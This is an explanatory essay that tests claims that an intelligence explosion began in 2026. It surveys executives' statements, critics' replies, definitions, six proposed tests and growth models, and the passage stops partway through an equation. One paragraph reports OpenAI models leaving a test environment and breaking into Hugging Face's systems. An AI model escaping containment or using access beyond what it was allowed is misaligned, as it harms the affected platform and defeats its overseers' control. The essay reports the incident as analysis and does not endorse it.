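# Has an intelligence explosion begun? How to test the claim that the singularity is here

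## Who says the singularity has begun, and what they mean

The singularity is a contested name for a turning point in history caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Mathematicians use the word for a point at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity in finite time, and writers on technology borrowed it for a future in which machines improve faster than people can follow. A related term, intelligence explosion, means an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to describe the singularity as already happening.

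### The statements of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX, wrote "We have entered the Singularity" on X on 4 January, according to the blog Pa Rock's Ramble (2026). A few days later, the Italian news agency LaPresse reported that he had described the singularity on a podcast as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, from within which nothing escapes. By the end of the month he was making a weaker claim. Reacting to Moltbook, a social network on which AI programs post to one another, he wrote of "just the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. Also in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). He was therefore placing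 the start of the singularity before AI surpasses the smartest humans. In July he dropped the qualification and posted "We are in the Singularity", which Shivam's *AI singularity explained* dates to 22 July.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was more careful. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he said on 19 May, closing the company's annual developer conference. *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as saying a few hours later that the word, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". The two remarks do not quite fit together, because the first suggests that the singularity is still ahead and the second that it has already begun. Speaking at Stanford, Hassabis predicted that in ten years people will realise that they were standing in the foothills at this time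 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). His evidence was that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) and AI coding had started to work, and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. This evidence concerns how useful AI has become and does not establish how much AI contributes to its own improvement.

The remark that drew the most attention came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added, "This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a decade earlier Altman and his colleagues had discussed superintelligent AI casually over lunch, without expecting to see it themselves.

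The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of these executives had defined the term. This is slightly overstated, since Musk and Hassabis each offered a gloss, though not one that an outsider could check. Others have interpreted Altman's claim in different ways. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* defines the threshold as the point at which the technology can improve itself. Yaniv Romano, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Technion in Israel, took Altman to mean that AI "has become better than us at solving problems" in The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*. Either could be true without the other. A system might prove theorems better than any mathematician and still contribute little to the design of its successor, or automate much of AI research and still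 be unreliable at legal work.

Altman had been more exact a year earlier. In his June 2025 blog essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started". Kahn (2025) explains in *Past the event horizon?* that "takeoff" is a term of art for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. But Altman described a milder process, in which researchers were using AI tools to find insights and build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it was different from a system "completely autonomously updating its own code".

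*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. People may do much of the work or none of it. *Autonomous recursive self-improvement* is the strict case, in which an AI system designs, trains and checks a more capable successor without people making the necessary decisions. In 2025 Altman said that an early form of recursive self-improvement was happening but that the autonomous kind was not. The podcast remark did not include this qualification.

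The essay also describes progress in a way that is hard to reconcile with "this is the moment". Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, drew the opposite conclusion from the same picture in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Because the view is the same from everywhere on the curve, he argued, a sense of standing at a critical point is no evidence of being at one. The arithmetic supports Seth's point. If capability at time t is C(t) = C₀e^(gt), with a constant growth rate g, then the next T years multiply it by e^(gT), whatever the date. To show that something new had begun, one would need to measure a rise in g itself.

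### Three older meanings

The oldest definition still in use comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Marcus quotes the passage in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and calls the idea that AI has reached that point laughable.

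In Good's argument, a machine first surpasses people at everything, and then the explosion follows. The executives of 2026 describe something closer to the reverse, in which AI speeds up AI research while it is still weaker than people at other things. That order is also coherent. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine slightly better than its designers may find the next improvement so much harder than the last that its extra ability does not make up the difference. The gains would then shrink from one generation to the next.

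Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized the limit to prediction. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, and change then becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Vinge expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". Altman's essay is an odd announcement of the singularity by this standard, because it makes several forecasts, including novel insights from AI in 2026, robots at work in the physical world in 2027, and people still swimming in lakes in the 2030s. Altman did allow that the discoveries of 2035 are hard to imagine. But unpredictability is a poor test, since people fail to foresee things for many reasons that have nothing to do with superhuman machines.

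The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He described decades of accelerating change, with human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045. In his account, no single machine sets off the change. Altman's smooth curve and Musk's promised age of abundance resemble this more than they resemble Good's explosion. But none of the 2026 statements amounts to a claim that humans and computers have merged, which is Kurzweil's endpoint.

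### How developers build a frontier model

Whether AI is "helping to build AI" depends on what the building consists of. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. At its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Work on a new model usually goes through these stages, with a good deal of doubling back:

1. Ideas. Researchers propose a change, such as a new network design, a different mixture of training data or another way of giving feedback.
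2. Code. Engineers write the software that prepares the data and spreads the calculation over many chips.
3. Experiments. Teams try the ideas on small models first, because a full-sized attempt costs too much to waste, and keep what works.
4. The training run. The software shows the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with what does come next, and shifts every weight slightly so as to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training on tasks and feedback follows.
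5. Evaluation. Staff test the result for ability and for safety. Much of this relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Almost every stage consumes large amounts of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and carry out experiments. Jensen Huang, head of chip company Nvidia, wrote in September that OpenAI had trained its model Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang had deleted an earlier post giving the number as 300,000.

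A company can get a better model by buying more compute, or by finding methods and data that get more capability from the compute it has. The second route is called software progress. AI labour can contribute to it most directly, because a language model can produce ideas and code, while chips need factories and electricity. But software progress also depends on compute, because ideas have to be tested, so a laboratory that produces a thousand new ideas a day may just have more of them waiting for chips.

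In 2025, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind, with a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. A coding agent is a language model together with the program code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent read the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposed and made one change to its code, and took the test again. It saved working versions in an archive, and later rounds could start from these even if they scored worse than the versions they came from. Kahn reports that after 80 generations, the score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements still worked when the researchers swapped in a different underlying model, so they came from the surrounding code rather than from new model weights. People had also built the self-improvement loop and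 chosen the benchmark. This is recursive self-improvement of one component, which is some way from an AI system producing the next frontier model.

The main dispute is over how much of the rest of AI development has been automated too. As of August 2026, people still chose research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) points out that writing most of a company's code is a smaller task than designing a successor model, which includes designing the network's architecture, choosing the training data, evaluating the model and getting it to behave as intended.

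### The replies

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney gave the most systematic denial. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), they argue that today's AI lacks both features that Vinge's definition requires. They say it does not improve itself, because a finished model's weights stay fixed while it runs, and people must start another training run to get a smarter one. They also say it does not "surpass" human intelligence, because there is no single scale on which to rank humans and machines.

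The point about fixed weights is correct, but it doesn't rule out Good's loop, which runs from one machine to the next. A model with fixed weights could still design a better successor. Riemer and Peter's observation that people start and direct the work matters more, but it describes current practice, which can change by degrees. They acknowledge that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them. The ladder isn't necessary, because we can compare AI with human experts one kind of work at a time.

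Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks that AI still lacks continual learning. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared current systems to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, was blunter and called the talk nonsense that sustains the hype. Yet he told Live Science that AI improving mainly through the use of AI to code and optimise itself is "certainly a thing slowly arriving", which is close to what Altman described in 2025. Crowcroft objects to the name, because people have used tools to make better tools since the flint age, and programmers have done so since the first compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions).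 His comparison is a good reason not to treat every feedback loop as an explosion, but it doesn't show whether this loop is stronger than the earlier ones, which depends on how much of the work the tool takes over.

In July, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Some commentators cited this security incident as a sign of the singularity. Critics answered that the models were pursuing a goal people had set and that the incident showed weak containment.

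Of these academics, only Romano thought Altman might be right, if the claim is that AI now solves problems better than people do. His example was a mathematical problem that no one without special training could solve. Stronger evidence came soon after, on 1 August, when OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, all verified in the proof-checking language Lean, as TechCentral reported. For mathematics at least, machine checking also eases what Romano called the burden of verification, the long human work of finding out whether an AI system's answer is correct. None of this shows whether people or AI systems build the next model. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African technology writer who believes the singularity has started, told TechCentral that the real test is recursive self-improvement, not such discoveries.

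Huang dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week, but he has declared more than once that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, most recently in September on the release of Astra. AGI usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive work, though in March Huang defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His two statements are compatible because AGI is a level of ability, which AI could reach without starting the process of an intelligence explosion.

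### What the speakers stand to gain

All of these executives have money at stake. OpenAI and Google sell AI models, Musk spoke in January as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into the start-up Recursive Superintelligence. Huang sells chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, puts the complaint mildly, calling Altman "hardly a disinterested observer".

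The statements themselves are therefore weak evidence. If an executive would announce the singularity whether or not it had begun, the announcement should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it has. The claim may still be true, because a commercial motive has no effect on how fast AI is improving. Nor do commercial motives always lead executives to make the claim. Huang, who profits from demand for AI as much as anyone, plays down the singularity, and in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) he worries that "science fiction" will lead Washington to slow adoption. A speaker's record is a better reason for doubt than motive. Electrek (2026) points out that in 2024 Musk predicted AGI by 2025.

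But ignoring interested parties altogether would mean missing evidence. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand who does not think the singularity has clearly begun, told TechCentral that the companies will at first hold much of the relevant evidence, so outsiders will partly depend on what they disclose.

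## Turning the claim into tests

Even if the companies opened all their records, outsiders would still need to know which ones count as evidence. People agree on how to check whether a model scored 90% on a benchmark. "The singularity has begun" is harder to check because both "singularity" and "begun" need defining.

### Why "it has begun" is hard to check

Philosophers call a term vague when it has no clear boundary, as with "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains makes a heap. This is the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to an ancient puzzle. The same reasoning applies to an intelligence explosion. If AI does 1% of the work of building its successor, nobody would call that an explosion, and adding one more percentage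 point never seems to turn it into one.

But a word with an unclear boundary can still have clear cases. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) gives the example of "bald", which clearly applies to Picasso and clearly doesn't apply to the Count of Monte Cristo. "Intelligence explosion" has clear cases too. There is no explosion if people do all the research and progress continues at its old pace, but there would be one if AI systems made ten years' worth of progress in a month with nobody directing them. So the claim is meaningful, although arguing over whether the explosion started in March or July would be a waste of time.

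*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists supervaluationism among the most popular theories of vague language. On this theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Even someone who rejects the theory can use its method of writing down the precise versions of a claim and checking each one.

A smooth exponential curve has no natural beginning because, as Seth observed, it looks the same from every point. Any start date therefore depends on which threshold we choose, such as the first model to outscore a typical engineer.

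"Begun" also refers to the future. In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto wrote about what he called narrative sentences, which describe one event by reference to later ones. His example was "The Thirty Years War begins". *What did Danto show?* retells his thought experiment about an Ideal Chronicler, who knows about everything as it happens and writes it all down. In 1618 the Chronicler could record that Protestant nobles had thrown Catholic officials out of a window in Prague, but not that a thirty years' war had begun, because nobody yet knew how long the fighting would last.

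"The intelligence explosion began in 2026" is a sentence of this kind. Two worlds could have exactly the same history up to the end of 2026, but in one AI progress keeps speeding up until a decade's advances take months, and in the other it levels off in 2028. The sentence would be true in the first world and false in the second, yet nobody could tell from records made in 2026 which world they were in.

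People have mistaken accelerating growth for a runaway process before. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or faster for much of that time. As Thorstad recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a famous model from 1960 projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Population growth was accelerating in 1960, but it was not a runaway process, and no one could have known that from the figures for 1960.

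*What did Danto show?* itself plays down the practical importance of this point, arguing that everybody knows some explanations have to wait and that this is no reason to stop investigating in the meantime. This is fair, and it suggests that researchers can study now whether AI progress is accelerating, but will have to wait to judge whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

Even in hindsight, we may not be able to settle how fast a transformation started. C. Knick Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) used new indices of industrial production to show that British industry grew about a third more slowly in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries than earlier estimates indicated. Slower growth towards the same end point means a higher starting point, so industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice what historians had assumed.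 N. F. R. Crafts's *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985) likewise argued that economic growth between the 1780s and the 1820s was "considerably slower" than earlier work suggested, and Crafts and Harley restated the view in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992).

The lower figures cover a period when inventors produced the spinning mule and better steam engines, but those inventions took decades to show in the totals. An AI transformation could likewise be under way while the wider economy grows slowly. People who feel certain that they are living through a sudden break may also be overestimating how sudden it is.

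Harley's revision came from a better measure. Another difficulty is that a measure can miss what it is supposed to represent. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, a term that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl established in 1955 for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives an example. Suppose engineers rate an AI system by how long it works, on average, before it makes a mistake. As the errors disappear, this number goes to infinity, and the graph shows a singularity. If the engineers plot the percentage of correct answers instead, the same performance only reaches 100%, perhaps on a narrow range of tasks. Ord notes that the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task that an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat like the first graph.

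Even with a good measure, whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so "faster than before" means little without a stated scale.

Researchers have not agreed on their terms either. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some people, including Musk, use "recursive self-improvement" whenever a model's abilities feed back into better models. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for full autonomy. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that words such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate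 fundamentally different ambitions.

Two papers from September 2026 define an intelligence explosion differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which years of advances are compressed into months. The second definition is more useful here because nobody could observe an infinite capability.

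It is still not a test, because it doesn't specify how many years of advances must fit into how many months, or what the advances must be in. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, urge governments to collect data that would help detect the onset of an explosion. In a note to that passage, they concede that operationalising the idea precisely, or making it measurable, is "tricky and remains an area for future work".

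### The premises of the explosion argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already done part of this work by breaking Good's argument into premises:

1. Equivalence. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Amplification. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

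Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

The argument depends mostly on amplification, Good's step from each machine to a better one. For this step to keep repeating, a gain in intelligence must always bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and names several ways it could fail, including diminishing returns and the possibility that more intelligent systems are not better designers.

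He then restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The argument requires an ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. His example is programming. A second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, has to rise with the first, and somebody or something has to use these abilities. He summarizes a singularity as self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation.

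This version doesn't require intelligence to be measured on a single scale, and it fits what the executives describe better than Good's original does. Chalmers says that in principle the process could start in a system far below human level overall, if it could improve itself or design better systems.

Thorstad disputes the growth assumption. He argues that it is an extraordinary claim that the speed-up will continue until machines exceed people by several orders of magnitude, because research normally yields less for the same effort over time. Regulators in the United States approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. This objection, if it succeeds, defeats only the claim of self-amplification. Whether AI is reliable and whether people still make the decisions in AI laboratories are separate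 questions that need separate tests.

### Six tests

| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | On a scale fixed in advance, capability grows faster than its own earlier trend, and keeps doing so over several model releases | The old trend continues, however steep it is, or the speed-up vanishes with the next few models |
| Attribution to AI | With the same people, chips and money but no AI labour, most of the speed-up would disappear | Extra chips, extra staff or new human ideas explain most of the speed-up |
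| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress would go on speeding up even if human labour and compute stopped growing | Without that growth, progress would settle at a steady rate or slow down |
| Autonomous recursive self-improvement | An AI system designs, trains and checks a more capable successor, and people make none of the necessary decisions | People choose the direction, rescue the training run or decide which results to trust |
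| Broad superhuman reliability | AI does better than human experts at most kinds of work, and does so consistently | AI wins in a few fields only, or only when someone picks its best attempt |
| Transformation outside the laboratories | Because of AI, economic output, work or science departs sharply from its earlier trend | AI companies change a great deal while everything else keeps to its trend |

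Some of these tests need a rule for what counts. For attribution, the hard case is growth funded by revenue. A better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which are used to train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and consider it self-evident that it already operates inside AI companies. But a car maker that spends its profits on a better factory has the same kind of loop, so the attribution test counts only research done by AI itself. Even then, the causes are hard to separate. Chan and colleagues point out that compute and software improved together in the past, so gains that seem to come from better software may really come from more chips.

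Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on what would happen under conditions that no company intends to create, so researchers have to infer the answer from estimates of how strongly each part of the loop acts on the next. Acceleration that passes the test may also not last. If AI speeds up only some parts of model-building, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that end when the remaining parts limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, if a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, better code can at most double that.

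Autonomy is hard to test because we have to decide which human decisions are necessary. Riemer and Peter rule out every loop that people start, which is too strict. Suppose a manager approved a budget, went away for a month and came back to a finished, better model. Few people would deny that the AI system had built it. The manager paid the bill and gave permission but made no design decisions, such as picking the most promising of twenty experiments.

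Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes three milestones that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed for automation in any sector. At adequacy, machines can barely keep the work going without people. At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would speed up the work. An AI system could pass the autonomy test at adequacy while being a much worse researcher than the staff it replaced.

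Economists have proposed numerical thresholds for transformation. In Cunningham's collection, William Nordhaus places the singularity at economic growth of 20% a year, and Tom Davidson reserves "explosive growth" for world output rising by more than 30% a year. At 20%, output doubles in a little under four years. In 2008 Robin Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years, or about 5% growth a year. The Industrial Revolution would not have come close to either threshold. A smaller break in the trend could still matter a lot, so a verdict on this test should include the size of the change.

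### Which test implies which

Passing the attribution test implies passing the acceleration test, because AI can't have caused a speed-up that didn't happen. But a company may accelerate without any help from AI, for example by suddenly tripling its stock of chips. AI can also do a great deal of research without producing any acceleration. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need all the extra labour from AI just to stay on its old trend.

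Self-sustaining acceleration implies acceleration and very nearly implies attribution. Progress cannot keep speeding up unless it is already speeding up, and if it does so after people and compute stop growing, AI labour is the main remaining explanation. Research could also speed up without AI if new ideas made further ideas much easier to find, but Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort just to keep growth steady.

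An intelligence explosion requires a very large acceleration caused by AI. Chan and colleagues add that if the explosion runs on software alone, the acceleration must also be self-sustaining. Self-sustaining acceleration isn't sufficient, because it could raise growth from 10% to 12% a year and then stall, without having compressed years of progress into months.

The autonomy test is separate from all of these. An AI system might, with nobody's help, build a successor that is 10% more capable than itself. That successor might build one that is 5% better again, and the next gain might be 2.5%. Chalmers uses these percentages to illustrate diminishing returns. If the halving continues, even an endless line of successors ends up only about 21% above the starting point, although the process is autonomous recursive self-improvement in the strictest sense.

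In the opposite case, people at a laboratory choose every research question and approve every training run, while AI agents write the code and carry out the experiments. Projects that used to take three months now take one, and capability improves twice as fast as before. If most of the gain would disappear without the agents, the laboratory meets the tests for acceleration and attribution but not the one for autonomy. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who calls this kind of compounding boost to laboratories' productivity the "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement, as distinct from a "maximalist" version in which an AI system designs its own successor.

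Broad superhuman reliability does not require a loop of any kind. Human researchers could build a model that beats lawyers, doctors and engineers at their own work nearly every time, and then never use it for AI research, because the law forbids it or they think it too dangerous. Such a model might not even be able to improve itself, since "most kinds of work" need not include AI research. If AI research is included, the model has what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability, meaning that AI could match human researchers at equal cost. They stress that this is different from automation, because companies may keep employing people.

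An explosion inside the laboratories also doesn't guarantee a transformation outside them. AI may improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as making its own software more efficient, and much more slowly at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues model this split between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. According to Chan and colleagues, even AI that was generally more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Transformation could also come without an explosion. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, businesses might still need years to find uses for what already exists, and those uses could change the economy.

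### Whether an explosion needs full autonomy

The case for saying yes is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up progress. Suppose one round of improvement takes 100 days, and human decisions account for ten of them. If AI cuts the other 90 days to nothing, the round still takes ten days, so progress can speed up tenfold at most. If the decisions take 30 days, the limit is a little over threefold. The economist Charles Jones makes a similar point about the whole economy, where he expects "weak links" to hold back growth until AI has automated the vast majority of them.

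However, even a tenfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about five weeks. That meets Chan and colleagues' definition, with people still making decisions in every round. The human share could also fall below ten days, since people may delegate more each time. Chan and colleagues also cite a model in which AI automates both software and hardware research. In that model, an explosion is possible in principle if automation proceeds fast enough, even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

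Much of the disagreement comes from the two definitions. Ord shows that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop, shrinks towards zero. That is impossible if a person has to think about anything in each round, so an explosion in the infinite sense requires full autonomy. An explosion that compresses years into months can begin without full autonomy, though a fixed amount of human work per round would limit how far it could go.

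### Altman's sentence as six claims

"We are now, like, in the singularity" could mean any or all of the following:

1. AI capability is growing faster than its own earlier trend.
2. Most of this speed-up would vanish if the laboratories had to do without AI labour.
3. Progress would go on speeding up even if the laboratories hired nobody and added no compute.
4. An AI system has designed, trained and checked a more capable successor without people making the necessary decisions.
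5. AI does most kinds of expert work better than the experts, and does so consistently.
6. AI has pushed the economy, work or science well off its earlier trend.

Evidence can help show whether each of these is true. Suppose it confirmed the first two and refuted the other four. Altman could say he was right, because AI would be speeding up its own development, which is roughly what he described in 2025. Marcus could say Altman was wrong, because Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, and no such machine would exist. They would agree on all six answers and disagree only about which of the six must be true for the word "singularity" to apply.

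The size of the speed-up is open to interpretation in the same way, because no measurement can show whether doubling the pace is enough to justify a word that Vinge used for the end of the human era. The label also depends on what happens next. If progress stalled in 2028, historians would probably not say that the singularity began in 2026, even if all six claims had been true at the time. Altman also said on the same podcast that he expected the singularity to be "hugely positive", which is partly a forecast and partly a value judgement. A person could accept all six claims and still reject it.

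## What growth models say an explosion would look like

Researchers use growth models to judge whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Most of these models derive from one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply a simple version of it to AI.

### The standard model

The model is a single equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

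A is the quality of AI software. Most researchers measure it as efficiency, so A triples if new methods do the same job with a third of the compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A is rising. E is research effort, which is the number of human and AI researchers, adjusted for their productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a value below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as the software improves, so a company has to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace.

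Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies more researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If they find a way to run themselves with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, it falls.

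Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Roughly, when research effort doubles, software quality doubles r times, so r = 2 means that twice the effort makes software four times as good. If r is above 1, fully automated research speeds up, and if r is below 1, it slows down. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which also crosses 1 when λ equals β but generally differs from the ratio otherwise. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2.

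Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* illustrates r above 1 with human population. More people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. The same growth misled forecasters in 1960, which shows that r can stay above 1 for centuries and then drop.

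### A worked example

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They use 4.5 months for the first doubling, an estimate of how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The table compares these shortening doublings with a trend that keeps doubling every 4.5 months.

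| Doubling | Time it takes if r is 1.39 (months) | Months since the start | Months since the start on the steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 22.5 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 27.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 31.5 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.8 | 36.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 40.5 |

The two curves are almost the same for the first six months, by which point software is about 2.6 times as good as at the start if progress is accelerating and 2.5 times as good if it isn't. After a year, it is about 13 times as good with acceleration and 6 times as good without. Even that roughly twofold gap would be hard to detect, since the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for the normal pace of software progress range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Five months later the difference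 would be obvious, because software would have improved about 500-fold instead of 14-fold.

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Nine doublings take a little over 17 months, and at that point AI makes a year's progress at today's rate in about five weeks. If the pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take only 19 months, and A would then become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The usual view is that the equation might fit well for a while but would fail before then.

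### How far to trust the estimates of r

The exponents in this example are averages from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compared the growth in published papers with the pace of software progress in three areas of AI. Its central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

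A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, although duplicated work should keep that figure to two at most. Ho and Whitfill call exponents like this unrealistic. They explain that they have too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is still about right.

But even a correct ratio would not establish the timetable, because the speed of the take-off depends on the difference between λ and β. If we halve both exponents, r is still 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17. So the weak evidence that r is above 1 gives little support to any particular date.

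The number of papers is also a rough measure of research effort. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind them. Research outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly than research inside them, and counting it would raise the estimate of r. But compute grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent software progress may have come from bigger computers, in which case r is lower than estimated.

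Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort using OpenAI's staff and compute. They estimate that software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, in natural logarithms, while compute grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, so total effort grew at about 1.15. This makes r about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

### Why faster than exponential need not mean infinite

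Whatever its value, r belongs to one particular family of equations, in which progress depends on a power of A. In that family, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. If software improves at a speed f(A) that depends on its current quality, the time needed to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the moment at which A becomes infinite:

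t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value A₀ to infinity

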